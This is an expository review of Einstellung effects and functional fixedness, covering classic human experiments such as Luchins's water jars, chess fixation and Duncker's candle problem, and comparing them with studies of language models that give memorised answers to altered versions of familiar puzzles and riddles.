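# Einstellung effects in people and language models on altered versions of familiar problems

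## What an Einstellung effect is and how altered problems reveal it

An Einstellung effect occurs when earlier experience leads a solver to use a familiar method even though a better one, or the only correct one, is available. Psychologists have studied it in people since the 1940s, mostly with small puzzles. Since 2023, computer scientists have used the same name for a failure of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

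The usual human example of an Einstellung effect uses three water jars. A person solves several problems in a row by filling the biggest jar, B, and pouring off enough to fill jar A once and jar C twice. In the next problem, jars A, B and C hold 15, 39 and 3 units, and the goal is to measure 18. Most people with that practice repeat the same method (39 − 15 − 3 − 3), although they could simply fill A and C (15 + 3).

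A common example for language models is a river-crossing puzzle. In the original, a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage in a boat with room for only one of them, without ever leaving the wolf alone with the goat or the goat alone with the cabbage. Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, gave the farmer a boat with three secure, separate compartments, so that everything could cross in one trip. They found that models at the time often answered altered puzzles like this with the published solution to the original.

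Each case involves a familiar procedure, which is the sequence of steps that solves the original or practised problem. Each also involves a set, which is the solver's readiness to use one method, produced by recent practice or long-held knowledge. The Einstellung effect is the harm that a set does to the solver's performance, though usually a set does no harm. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, describe the effect as the downside of a normally efficient mechanism: people deal quickly with familiar situations by relying on what worked before, and they would get very little done if they treated every situation as new.

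Definitions of the Einstellung effect differ slightly. Bilalić and colleagues describe a mental process in which an idea that comes at once in a familiar context keeps the solver from considering alternatives. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, define it by behaviour, as the tendency to keep using practised strategies after they stop being efficient or effective. The behavioural definition is more useful for comparing people with machines, because an experimenter can apply it to a program without first deciding whether ideas occur to it.

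### Where the name comes from

*Einstellung* is an everyday German word for a setting or an attitude. The physiologist Johannes von Kries used it for a changeable state that redirects a person's associations. He compared it to the setting of railway points, which send every train down the same branch until somebody moves them.

Abraham Luchins first described the Einstellung effect in a doctoral thesis published in 1942, according to *Reconstructing the Einstellung Effect* (Binz and Schulz, 2022). Luchins was an assistant to Max Wertheimer, the main founder of Gestalt psychology, a school that studied perception and thought as organised wholes. Gestalt psychologists separated reproductive thinking, which applies what a person already knows, from productive thinking, which goes beyond it. The jar problems put these two kinds of thinking in conflict. In a 1950 abstract, which Psychology Software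 Tools reproduces, Abraham and Edith Luchins wrote that they were concerned with the point at which "instead of the individual mastering the habit, the habit masters the individual".

*Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) seems to be the first paper to apply the term to language models. Alavi Naeini, Saqur and colleagues wrote in it that nobody had yet examined these ideas systematically in AI. They used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, where contestants sort sixteen words into four groups and the puzzle-setters include words that suggest false groups. In one puzzle, for example, Churchill, Marx and Castro look like a set of historical figures. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did much worse than the show's contestants. The paper uses the term rather loosely, since a misleading word in a new puzzle is quite different from a procedure that used to work.

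The closer parallel is *Misguided Attention* (2024), a collection of slightly changed versions of famous riddles and paradoxes by the programmer cpldcpu. It names the Einstellung effect as the human counterpart of how models responded to them. *MedEinst* (2026) has since applied the term to medical cases in which subtle counter-evidence should overturn the diagnosis that first comes to mind.

### Minutes of practice and years of knowledge

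Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, point out that a set can come from the experiment itself or from long before it. The jar set comes from the experiment. In Crooks and McNeil's version, students who solved five practice problems needed about 41 seconds on average for the last one, so a few minutes' work was enough for them to learn the method. Problems used to create a set are called set-inducing problems.

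Chess players develop mental sets over years of play, so an experiment doesn't need a warm-up to induce one. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed strong players a position that White can win either by a smothered mate, a five-move pattern that every good player knows, or by a less familiar mate in three. The players saw the smothered mate almost immediately.

A mental set formed by solving a few problems may not behave like one formed through years of expertise. Bilalić and colleagues object that someone who has just solved a handful of jar problems is hardly an expert in them, so the jar results cannot by themselves show that expertise makes people rigid. Experts know many methods and have long practice in choosing between them, while participants in the jar experiments have one method that they learned minutes earlier.

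### What a language model brings to a puzzle

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it to predict the next word of a text (Binz and Schulz, 2023, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*), though the unit is often a fragment of a word. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct word more probable. It repeats this over hundreds of billions of words or more. To answer a question, the trained model predicts a word, adds it to the text, and predicts again.

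The wolf, goat and cabbage puzzle appears on many web pages, usually with its solution, so a model that predicts those pages well will tend to continue the puzzle with "take the goat across first". But the web also has many other crossing puzzles with the working written out, and predicting those requires a more general method of tracking who is on which bank, checking for forbidden pairs and bringing a passenger back if necessary. Training can leave a model with both the memorised answer and the method, and they are hard to tell apart from the model's output because a recited solution also includes its steps. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about riddles. The reasoning behind each riddle is online along with the answer, so a model may have memorised what reasoning looks like.

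They also tested how far memory was involved by giving each model the first 40% of a well-known riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost verbatim. The better a model had memorised a riddle, the more likely it was to solve that riddle (odds ratio 1.43) and the less likely it was to solve an altered version with the trick removed (odds ratio 0.76). These are correlations, but they are what we would expect if memorisation caused the failures on altered riddles.

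A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it answers, but its context varies. The context includes the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the words the model has already produced. Models pick up patterns from their context and continue them, so a set can also form there. A set from training roughly corresponds to the one a chess player develops over years, and a set from context to the one people develop during the jar practice. *MemTrapBench* (2026) deliberately builds the second kind, with a conversation that can run to 30 or 40 turns of one complicated strategy before presenting a problem that a simple strategy would solve. One difference from people is that starting a new conversation completely removes a set formed in context, while no one can do the same for a student who has just spent ten minutes on the jar problems.

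Developers train reasoning models to write a long chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer. The chain becomes part of the context, so the model can take account of a changed detail or correct a false start before giving its final answer. This helped early on. By January 2025, cpldcpu reported steady improvement on the altered puzzles, especially since OpenAI's o1 models introduced such reasoning. That May, UCSF NeuroAI Lab's *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong and The problem with Multiturn conversations* (2025) noted that most models without such reasoning still struggled with Williams and Huckle's questions, while the reasoning models took too long for uses such as live voice conversation.

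Researchers therefore need to report the model's reasoning setting with each result. Fascendini and colleagues tested recent systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but with extended reasoning switched off throughout. With reasoning at its highest setting, four leading models averaged 0.796 out of 1 on a river-crossing puzzle in *GIM* (2026) that adds weight limits and a dove whose lift lightens the load. That puzzle is much harder than the farmer puzzle with three compartments, so the models may have lost the remaining fifth of the marks for reasons unrelated to the old solution.

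### Long solutions and wrong ones

A familiar procedure can hinder a solver in two ways. On what psychologists call a critical problem, the procedure still works but takes more steps than a simpler method, as with the 18 units of water. On an extinction problem, the familiar procedure fails but a simple method works. For example, jars of 28, 76 and 3 units with a target of 25 resemble the earlier problems, but the familiar procedure gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, and only the simple subtraction 28 − 3 gives the right amount.

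Language models also make both kinds of error, giving needlessly long solutions to some altered problems and wrong answers to others. The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle* describes models that took five crossings to move a farmer and two chickens in a boat that could hold all three. Their solution worked, but one crossing would have been enough. Williams and Huckle's altered Monty Hall problem produced a wrong answer. In the original, a game-show host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and the contestant then does better to switch. In the altered version, the host offers a different door without opening any, so switching gains nothing. Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's models of 2024, answered as if this were the original problem, replying that switching is always an advantage.

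A needlessly long solution is the weaker evidence of rigidity, because it can be sensible. Crooks and McNeil told their students to work as quickly as they could while staying accurate. A student who already has a working method has little reason to look for another, and the search might well take longer than the extra pouring. Extra moves do count as a failure when the task calls for a short or efficient solution. The chess players were told to find the *shortest* win, and Williams and Huckle ask how the farmer can cross *efficiently*. In *MemTrapBench*, likewise, only the simple method gets the top score, and a needlessly long solution is marked down.

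### How the test works

Failure on a hard problem is weak evidence of an Einstellung effect. To show the effect, an experimenter keeps the features that make the problem look familiar, changes what it requires, and tests whether the familiarity causes the failure. This test needs a comparison, which can be made in two ways.

The older way to reveal an Einstellung effect is to compare practised solvers with people who have no mental set. Luchins gave some people the test problems without the practice. Only 5% of them failed the extinction problem, compared with 64% of those who had practised, according to figures cited by Bilalić and colleagues. Since so few people failed without the practice, the practice must have made the problem hard.

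The other way is to remove the cue and test the same solver. According to earlier work that Ellis and Reingold review, people find HEART more slowly, and less often, when the letters appear as EARTH than when they appear as THREA. Both arrangements have the same letters, but only EARTH is a familiar word. A matched problem like THREA is a competence control, because solving it shows that the solver can do what the altered problem requires. In the chess study, Bilalić and colleagues moved a single bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked but the three-move win still did. All of the Candidate Masters, who are well above average players, then found the three-move win, though none had found it while the smothered mate was available.

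For language models, the choice between these comparisons depends on where the set came from. If it came from the context, the experimenter can ask the same question in a fresh conversation, which is a clean control. If it came from training, there is no practical way to remove the wolf-and-goat puzzle from the finished model, so the experimenter has to compare matched problems or compare the model with people.

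Fascendini and colleagues tested people and language models on 30 riddles and on versions with a few words changed to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. Nine models averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. A hundred human participants showed the opposite pattern, scoring 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions, after the researchers excluded responses from people who already knew the riddle.

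The human scores show that the altered riddles are not obscure, but they don't quite show that the models could have solved them. A better control for that would be to give the models the same arithmetic about days of the week in a sentence that doesn't sound like a riddle. GPT-5.4 would very likely pass, but the control is needed to confirm it.

How the solver goes wrong also matters. If the familiar procedure is responsible, the wrong answers should resemble what it would produce, and the experimenter should specify those answers in advance. *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) does this for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks such as operating websites. It holds a stored set of instructions fixed, changes what the task requires, and specifies beforehand which features of a response will count as signs that the agent is following the outdated instructions. The models'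 errors on the altered riddles fit the pattern closely, since 90.8% of them came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

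## The water-jar experiments

Karl Zener and Karl Duncker used the basic design before Luchins's thesis, in unpublished experiments in Berlin between 1925 and 1930. People solved a run of problems in one way and then usually overlooked the obvious, simple solution to a test problem, according to Shulman's 1951 master's thesis at McGill University, *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*. Luchins developed the design into a research programme. The 1942 monograph, *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, and the studies that followed it covered thousands of people of all ages and levels of schooling, and varied the conditions to find out what made the set stronger or weaker.

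### The eleven problems

Each problem gives the capacities of two or three jars and an amount of water to measure out. Solvers may fill and empty the jars as often as they like but must always fill a jar to its limit, as Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* explains. In most versions, solvers use no real water and just write down a calculation.

The original list appears in *同一問題による同一大学・同一学部学生の15年間の変化* (2006), a Japanese study whose title means roughly "fifteen years of change among students of one faculty on the same problem".

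| No. | Role | A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C gives | Short method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Example | 29 | 3 | – | 20 | – | A − 3B |
| 2 | Set-inducing | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 3 | Set-inducing | 14 | 163 | 25 | 99 | 99 | – |
| 4 | Set-inducing | 18 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 5 | – |
| 5 | Set-inducing | 9 | 42 | 6 | 21 | 21 | – |
| 6 | Set-inducing | 20 | 59 | 4 | 31 | 31 | – |
| 7 | Critical | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | A − C |
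| 8 | Critical | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | A + C |
| 9 | Extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | A − C |
| 10 | Critical | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | A + C |
| 11 | Critical | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | A − C |

In problem 2, the solver fills jar B, which holds 127 units, and pours from it into jar A until A is full, which leaves 106 in B. Filling jar C from B leaves 103, and emptying C and filling it from B again leaves 100. The formula is B − A − 2C. The same formula solves problems 3 to 6, which use different numbers, so it becomes familiar.

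In problem 7, the first critical problem, the formula still works: 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20. But the solver could also fill jar A and pour off enough to fill jar C once, since 23 − 3 = 20. The jars are in the same order as before, with the largest in the middle, so the layout gives no sign of this shorter method.

An extinction problem can differ from a critical one by a single number. The last critical problem on Luchins's list has jars of 14, 36 and 8 units and a target of 6, and the formula gives the right answer. Greenberg, Reiner and Meiran (2012), in *Mind the Trap*, used a version in which jar B holds 39 units instead of 36. The formula now gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9 instead of 6, but 14 − 8 still gives 6.

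The control group skipped problems 2 to 6 and went straight to the test problems. Luchins then compared how many people in each group used the familiar procedure on problems 7 and 8, how well they handled problem 9, and how many went back to the procedure on problems 10 and 11 after it had failed on problem 9.

Two problems on the list are flawed because they have extra solutions. Solvers can get the right amount in problem 2 with B − 9C (127 − 27 = 100), and in problem 8 by filling jar C six times. Later experimenters have therefore often changed the numbers or excluded people who found a third solution.

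### What people did with and without the practice

The practice made a large difference in the early studies. Of 1,093 people who did the critical problems without it, only 0.6% used the familiar procedure, according to the figures in the Japanese study. After five set-inducing problems, 83% used it. In a group of college freshmen that Shulman cites, 77% used it on the first two critical problems and over 60% still used it on the last two, so the extinction problem in between led only a minority of them to stop using it. On the extinction problem, 64% of people with practice failed, compared with 5% of those without it.

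Crooks and McNeil repeated the experiment in 2009 with 81 American undergraduates. They used Luchins's own test problems and left out anyone who had heard of the jar puzzles. Luchins had said that the number of practice problems made no difference beyond the first one, but had never tested this systematically. Crooks and McNeil therefore randomly assigned students to receive 0, 1, 5, 10, 20 or 40 practice problems.

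| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both early critical problems | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both late critical problems | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

Luchins was partly right about the early critical problems. A single practice problem produced most of the effect, reducing the share of students who used the short method on both from 76% to 22%. But more practice made it harder for students to abandon the practiced method later. After 40 practice problems, fewer than half solved the extinction problem, which needs one subtraction. The groups averaged 13 or 14 students, so the individual percentages are rough, and the decline on the extinction problem just reached statistical significance (p = .048). The decline in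 the overall score, which combines all five test problems, was much clearer.

The main difference from the 1942 results is in the extinction problem. Most people in Luchins's experiments failed it after five practice problems. In 2009, every student who had done five practice problems solved it, and the failure rate was similar to Luchins's only after 40. The 2009 students were undergraduates working alone at their own pace, whereas many of Luchins's participants were schoolchildren in a classroom, which may account for much of the gap. The preference for the long solution has replicated more reliably than the failures on the extinction problem.

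The Japanese study covered a longer period, testing 459 students from one science faculty in 1988, 1989, 1990 or 2003. The students did zero, two or four practice problems and then two critical ones. In 1988, 69% of those without practice used a short method on both critical problems, compared with 43% after two practice problems and about 22% after four. In 2003 the figures were 43%, 6.5% and 3%. Practice lowered the share every time. The share without practice also fell, but the whole drop came between 1988 and 1990 and narrowly missed statistical significance. Experimenters can't use a control group from an older study when baselines differ this much.

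Psychologists still use the task, sometimes with new equipment and numbers. *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure* reports an experiment in which sixty students at Nagoya University worked with five jars instead of three while researchers studied where their attention went.

### Warnings and better practice

In the best-known attempt to break the set, Luchins had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, just before the first critical one. More than half of those warned found the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022). The warning contains no information about jars or arithmetic, so the people it helped must already have been able to find the short solution.

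Many people ignored the instruction, though, or didn't know what to do with it. Luchins and Luchins later reported that children interpreted the phrase in many different ways, and that some took it as just a few more words to remember.

By 1950 the Luchinses considered most of their attempts to prevent or weaken the set quite ineffective, according to their abstract, reproduced by Psychology Software Tools. That year they tried making the task concrete with real jars and liquid, but Shulman reports that this did not work very well either. The Luchinses thought that people had brought their attitudes toward arithmetic, and problem solving in general, into the experiment. That is plausible, since a school exercise usually consists of one method and a page of problems that it solves, but the failure of the real jars doesn't establish it.

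Luchins also alternated types of problem instead of giving a block of one type. Binz and Schulz, who reconstructed the data from the thesis, explain the results with a model in which people learn from the problems they have met and come to favour the method that has worked. If that is right, mixed practice should produce a weaker Einstellung effect, because no single method works every time.

### Speed and stress

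Pressure made the Einstellung effect much stronger. In an experiment described in Luchins and Luchins's *Rigidity of Behavior* (1959), experimenters told 98 elementary-school children that the test was timed, that it would affect their grades, and that the principal would see the results. They then remarked on how much slower the children were than younger ones. Some of the children cried. Only three solved the extinction problem, so 97% failed it, compared with 58% under ordinary conditions. Use of the familiar procedure on the critical problems rose from 70% to 98%.

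That experiment combined a time limit with humiliation, so we can't tell from it which one did the harm. Time pressure seems to matter by itself. Shulman reports that Milton Rokeach varied how long people had between seeing a problem and writing down their solution, and that those with the least time to reflect gave the most rigid solutions. Luchins also found that college students under time pressure stuck to the familiar procedure even after being told in advance to use the direct one.

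Stress may also matter, but its effect depends on what the experimenter measures. For a doctoral thesis in 1950, Robert Harris put people under stress by being abusive to them, giving them an unsolvable problem, or telling them that a personality test had revealed neurotic tendencies. The stressed group took longer over the extinction problem than a calmer group, but were no more likely to use the familiar procedure on the critical problem. Harris concluded that stress made it harder for people to abandon a set but did not make them more likely to form one.

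Emory Cowen's experiments from the same year suggest something similar. People whom Cowen had told about supposed flaws in their personalities were the most rigid, followed by people who had only failed at a problem, and then people under no stress. Participants who expected bad news about themselves but received praise did better than those who got the bad news.

### Age and schooling

The results on age are less consistent. Among children between nine and twelve, the older ones generally showed a stronger Einstellung effect, but Luchins had not controlled for intelligence or education. A later comparison covered 140 fifth-graders, 79 college students and 21 older adults with an average age of 43. Use of the familiar procedure before the extinction problem rose with age. On the extinction problem, however, the effect was least common among the college students, at 56%, compared with 68%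 of the children and 69% of the older adults. The last figure is weak evidence because the group was so small.

V. M. Ross (1952) made a better comparison by grouping adults by IQ, years of schooling and occupation. Among adults averaging about 61 years old, 65% failed the extinction problem, compared with 29% among those averaging 37. This suggests that recovering from a set gets harder late in life, and that differences in schooling don't explain it. But the study compared people of different ages at one time, so it can't rule out that the older generation had learned arithmetic differently.

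### Can meditation reduce the effect?

Greenberg and colleagues tested whether mindfulness meditation, which trains people to attend to the present moment without judging it, would make participants less likely to keep using the long formula they had practised. They told all participants to use the simplest and shortest solution. Participants got a rigidity point for each critical problem they solved with the long formula and for each extinction problem that took them over a minute.

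The first experiment compared experienced meditators, who had practised for more than eight years on average, with people who had signed up for their first retreat but had never meditated. The comparison group was well chosen because both groups were interested enough in meditation to pursue it. The 12 meditators in the analysis averaged 1.17 out of 5 points, and the 15 beginners averaged 2.93. The difference between the groups accounted for 19% of the variation in scores (eta squared = 0.19). But people who keep meditating for eight years may have been more flexible to begin with.

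To deal with that problem, the researchers offered 76 volunteers a free mindfulness course in the second experiment and randomly chose half to take it first, while the others waited. The course lasted six weeks, with seven two-hour sessions, a half-day retreat and at least 20 minutes of daily practice at home. Near the end of the course, those taking it averaged 2.19 points out of 6 on the jar task, while those on the waiting list averaged 3.42. Eta squared was 0.08, less than half the figure in the first experiment. The paper uses one-tailed tests, which make significance easier to reach because they count only a difference in the predicted direction, but the differences in both experiments would also pass the stricter two-tailed test.

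There are reasons to be careful with the second result. Only 53 of the 76 volunteers remained in the main analysis. The comparison group spent the six weeks waiting rather than taking a different course, so the benefit could have come from an instructor's attention or from wanting the course to work. It is also hard to check that the two groups started out equal. The researchers couldn't give the jar task beforehand, because the extinction problems reveal the short method, so they used a letter maze with a similar structure. The future meditators were already slightly less rigid on the maze (2.78 against 3.50), though the difference was not significant. Maze scores were also a poor guide to jar scores, with a correlation of only 0.10.

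Because participants were assigned at random, the most natural explanation is still that the course had some effect. A larger trial, with a different kind of course for comparison, would be needed to show that meditation was the part that helped.

### Does the task measure a rigid personality?

That correlation of 0.10 bears on an older dispute. Around 1950, several psychologists began using the jar problems as a kind of personality test. They reasoned that if some people are generally rigid, those people should be the ones who keep using B − A − 2C. Meer and Gebhard found that only people they had classified as insecure failed the extinction problem. Cowen and Thompson linked rigidity on the task to limited imagination and a narrow range of interests, as judged from the Rorschach inkblot test.

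Luchins disagreed. In Shulman's account, he attributed the effect to special factors in the situation rather than to a general tendency of the person.

The experiments give Luchins a good deal of support. Five practice problems took the use of the familiar procedure from almost nobody to a large majority, and a frightening test took it to nearly everybody. No personality trait changes in ten minutes. Intelligence didn't separate the children very well either: those who showed the effect had IQs from 51 to 160, and those who didn't had IQs from 75 to 155. (Among the adults in the second mindfulness experiment, lower scores on a university entrance test did go with more rigidity.)

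But a strong effect of the situation doesn't rule out a lasting trait. People in the same situation still differ, and Shulman remarks that a few never seem to become mechanised at all. To show that these differences reflect a trait, we would want to find the same people being rigid on different tasks and on different days.

Rigidity on the jar task correlated only weakly (0.10) with rigidity on a letter maze, which Greenberg and colleagues had chosen for its similarity to the jars. This means that rigidity on the maze predicted about 1% of the variation in rigidity on the jars. Some weeks passed between the two tests and half of the participants took a meditation course in the meantime, which would have weakened any relationship, but a strong general trait should still have produced a higher correlation. It is also hard to test whether people show the same rigidity on the jars a second time,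 because someone who has discovered the short method is no longer a suitable participant.

A person's character may affect how they respond to the jar problems under particular conditions, but a single score from the task is probably a poor measure of how rigid they are. In *Personal Need for Structure, the Einstellung Task, and the Effects of Stress*, Schultz and Searleman (1998) gave the problems to 172 people and measured how much each of them liked order and predictability. Those with a high need for structure were more likely to develop a set when under stress, but there was no significant relationship without stress. Need for structure did not predict who would persist with the old method, with or without stress.

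### Is it sensible to repeat a method that works?

Another objection is that repeating the formula can be quicker than looking for a shorter method. Shulman raised this objection in 1951, pointing out that a practised solver needs only a few seconds for a critical problem.

In an experiment in *Rule-Governed Performance and Sensitivity to Contingencies*, some participants were told at the start that one elaborate formula would solve all six of their jar problems. They worked quickly and missed the simpler solutions to the last three. The instruction led them to report that they kept the formula because it was fast and convenient and because they thought the experimenter wanted them to. Compared with other participants, they also expected fewer of the problems to have another solution, which was a reasonable inference from the instruction.

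Binz and Schulz argue that how good a solution is depends on the effort of finding it as well as its length, whereas psychologists have usually assumed that the shortest solution is best. In their model, a solver starts with preferences based on earlier problems and adjusts them to the new problem only as far as the available time allows. They assume that people prefer solutions that take little physical effort, avoid difficult computations, and learn what kind of problems they are dealing with. The model reproduced all the effects in Luchins's data, but only when it included all three assumptions. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* likewise explains rigid thinking by the mental effort people avoid, in this case the effort of keeping track of a task's details and of switching to another way of seeing it.

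This explains well why people form sets, and it may fully explain many of the long solutions. It works less well when the experimenter has explicitly asked for the shortest solution, as Greenberg and colleagues did. Their waiting-list group still averaged 3.42 rigidity points. At most 2 of those could have come from the extinction problems, so on average they must have used the long formula on at least a third of the critical problems, despite the instruction. They may not have taken it very seriously, but they can't have thought that any correct answer was as good as another.

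Shulman also tried an experiment in which the long route had a real disadvantage. Ten hungry rats learned to run up a short, direct path to food. Shulman then used a harness to force each of them along a zigzag path about fifty times. Once the harness was removed, the rats took the zigzag path far more often than they had before, although the short path they had learned was still open. Rats in a maze are very different from students doing arithmetic, but saving effort can't be the whole explanation for the rats' behavior unless looking for the other path itself took considerable effort.

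The extinction problem is a more direct answer to the objection. If people repeat the formula only because it works and looking for another method isn't worth the effort, they should look for one once the formula stops working. The solution is a single subtraction that almost everyone finds without the practice. Yet most of Luchins's practised participants failed, and in 2009 so did more than half of the students who had done 40 practice problems. According to Scientific American, people who couldn't solve the problem with their usual method gave up and called it impossible. Convenience doesn't explain that, because they ended up without an answer.

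One reason the answer is only partial is that it doesn't apply to everyone who gives a long solution. All of Crooks and McNeil's students with ten practice problems used the long formula at least once on the early critical problems, then solved the extinction problem. They could evidently abandon the formula when they needed to, so they may have used it earlier only because it was convenient. An experimenter who gives only critical problems can't distinguish these students from those who couldn't abandon it.

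The other reason is that a person can also fail the extinction problem while acting sensibly. After a formula has worked seven times in a row, a wrong result might well suggest a slip in the arithmetic, so it makes sense to check the sum before abandoning the method. Under a time limit, checking could use up all the time. That would still be an Einstellung effect, since the earlier practice kept the person from a solution they could otherwise have found, but checking first might be a good policy for most of the problems people meet.

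The old method also gets in the way of people who have already started looking for a new one, so checking can't fully explain the effect either. *Using position rather than color at the traffic light* describes studies in which participants thought aloud while working on jar problems. Even when they were trying to find an alternative, they kept starting with the wrong jar.

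## Functional fixedness in people and language models

Unlike the jar problems, where practice gets people stuck on a series of steps, functional fixedness is difficulty in seeing that an object can be used for something other than its usual purpose. The name comes from Karl Duncker, the Gestalt psychologist who had tried an early form of Luchins's design in Berlin. He published the main experiments in German in 1935, and an English translation followed in 1945.

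Functional fixedness differs from the jar problems mainly in where the set comes from. Jar solvers repeat a procedure that has just worked several times, whereas fixation on an object draws on what people already knew, as Öllinger, Meissner and colleagues (2017) point out in *Expectation Violation in Political Decision Making*. People think of a box as a container without any practice problems. In this respect, functional fixedness is more like the set that chess players bring to a game.

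Failures from functional fixedness also differ from Einstellung errors. A wrong answer to a jar problem can show that the solver used the formula. Someone who doesn't think of using a box as a shelf leaves the box alone and may try any number of other things, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of what caused it. Most of the evidence for functional fixedness therefore comes from comparing conditions.

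### The candle problem

In the task Duncker called the box problem, people had to mount three candles on a door at eye level. The candles lay on a table with a few thumbtacks, three pasteboard boxes about the size of matchboxes and many other objects, according to Behrens (2003), in *Thinking Outside of the Box*. Later experimenters have mostly used one candle, a box of tacks and a book of matches, and asked people to fix the candle to a wall so that no wax drips on the table below.

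To solve the candle problem, you empty the box of tacks, tack the box to the wall as a shelf, light the candle, drip some wax onto the shelf and stand the candle in the wax. Many people try to tack the candle itself to the wall or glue it there with melted wax, but neither works.

Duncker gave one group boxes containing tacks, matches and candles, and gave the other group the same boxes empty. The solution is the same for both groups, except that the first group must also empty the boxes. If the first group does worse, the likely reason is that they have seen the boxes used as containers. Psychologists call the full-box condition preutilization.

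In Duncker's very small experiment, all seven people given empty boxes solved the problem, compared with three of the seven given full ones. In 1952 Robert Adamson repeated the experiment with 57 students. Of those given empty boxes, 86% solved the problem, compared with 41% of those given full ones. The high success rate with empty boxes serves as a competence control, since it shows that most people were capable of solving the problem.

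Another possible explanation is that a full box looks like packaging, so people assume the experimenter is offering them the tacks but not the box. They would then be misunderstanding the rules rather than failing to see what a box can do.

The wording of the task matters. When Michael Frank and Michael Ramscar gave Stanford undergraduates a written version in 2003, only 23% solved it. Underlining phrases such as "box of matches" raised this to 55%, and underlining only the nouns raised it to 47%. Underlining every noun except "box" gave similar results, so the underlining probably didn't work just by drawing attention to the box. It may have led readers to treat the listed things as separate items. These results don't show whether people thought they weren't allowed to use the box, but a later experiment with children addresses that more directly.

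### The two-string problem

The other classic test, from *Reasoning in Humans* (Maier, 1931), is slightly older. Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a large room and asked students to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The students could use anything in the room, including poles, clamps, pliers, extension cords, tables and chairs.

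Three solutions are fairly obvious: anchor one cord to a chair partway across, lengthen one with an extension cord, or pull one in with a pole. Each time a student found one, Maier asked for a different way. He was interested in a fourth solution, which is to tie a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other.

Of the 61 students, 24 found the pendulum solution unaided, 23 found it after hints and 14 never did. For the first hint, Maier walked past the cord and casually set it swaying. Students who succeeded after a hint took 42 seconds on average. Most didn't mention the swaying cord when explaining how they got the idea.

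If the first hint failed, Maier handed the student a pair of pliers and said that they were the only object needed. The eighteen students who got this far immediately thought of using the pliers as tongs and wished for longer ones. Only one thought of using them as a weight, and three more did so after the cord swayed again.

The students' remarks about tongs are a vivid example of functional fixedness, but the experiment is weaker evidence than Duncker's because it has no group for whom the pliers' usual function was less prominent. The pendulum may be hard to think of whatever object is used as the weight. The students had also already produced several solutions of another kind, and Maier noticed that they kept varying these, especially the idea of anchoring a cord. Part of the difficulty could therefore come from a set formed during the session, as with the jars.

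Herbert Birch and Herbert Rabinowitz added the missing comparison in 1951. The only heavy objects they provided were an electrical switch and a relay. Beforehand, one group completed a circuit with the relay and another with the switch. Everyone in the relay group then used the switch as the pendulum weight, and most of the switch group used the relay. A control group with no circuit to complete used the two about equally.

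Functional fixedness can develop within minutes. After briefly using an object for one purpose, people in Birch and Rabinowitz's experiment passed it over when they needed a weight. Asked why, they said the object they had chosen was obviously the better weight. But the control group split evenly between the objects, which suggests that neither was obviously better.

### Why young children do better

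*Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000) found that young children are less prone to functional fixedness than older children, although their difficulty ignoring whatever is in front of them might suggest the opposite.

Sixty children were asked to help Bobo, a toy bear, reach a toy on a high shelf. Bobo had four building blocks, a few useless objects such as a coin and an eraser, and a wooden box. A tower of blocks was tall enough only if the child turned the box over and built on top of it. The other objects started inside the box for half of the children and next to it for the rest.

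| Age | Used the box: objects inside | Average time | Used the box: objects beside it | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 45 s | 80% | 56 s |
| 6 | 60% | 114 s | 90% | 51 s |
| 7 | 40% | 115 s | 89% | 29 s |

The times cover only the children who used the box. Older children were faster than the five-year-olds when the objects were beside the box, as we would expect, but slower when the objects were inside it. The five-year-olds took about the same time either way.

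Each group had only ten children, so these percentages could easily shift, but German and Defeyter also report two replications with 100 children in total. Among five-year-olds, 64% used the box when it was full and 65% when it was empty. Among seven-year-olds, 18% used it when it was full and 89% when it was empty.

In the replications, the experimenter pointed to the box and named it as one of the things Bobo had, so the seven-year-olds had good reason to think they could use it. Most of those with a full box still didn't use it. This is the best evidence against the idea that people merely misunderstand the rules.

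German and Defeyter think that young children have a looser idea of what an object is for than adults do. In studies they review, people learned about an object that one person had made to trap bugs and another now used to collect raindrops. Adults judged trapping bugs to be its real function 86% of the time, and four-year-olds 61%. If children count any deliberate use as a function, seeing a box hold toys should not make it harder for them to think of using it as a step.

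They also considered whether five-year-olds might not know what boxes are for. That seems unlikely, because children can accurately demonstrate the functions of familiar objects from age two and describe them in words by four.

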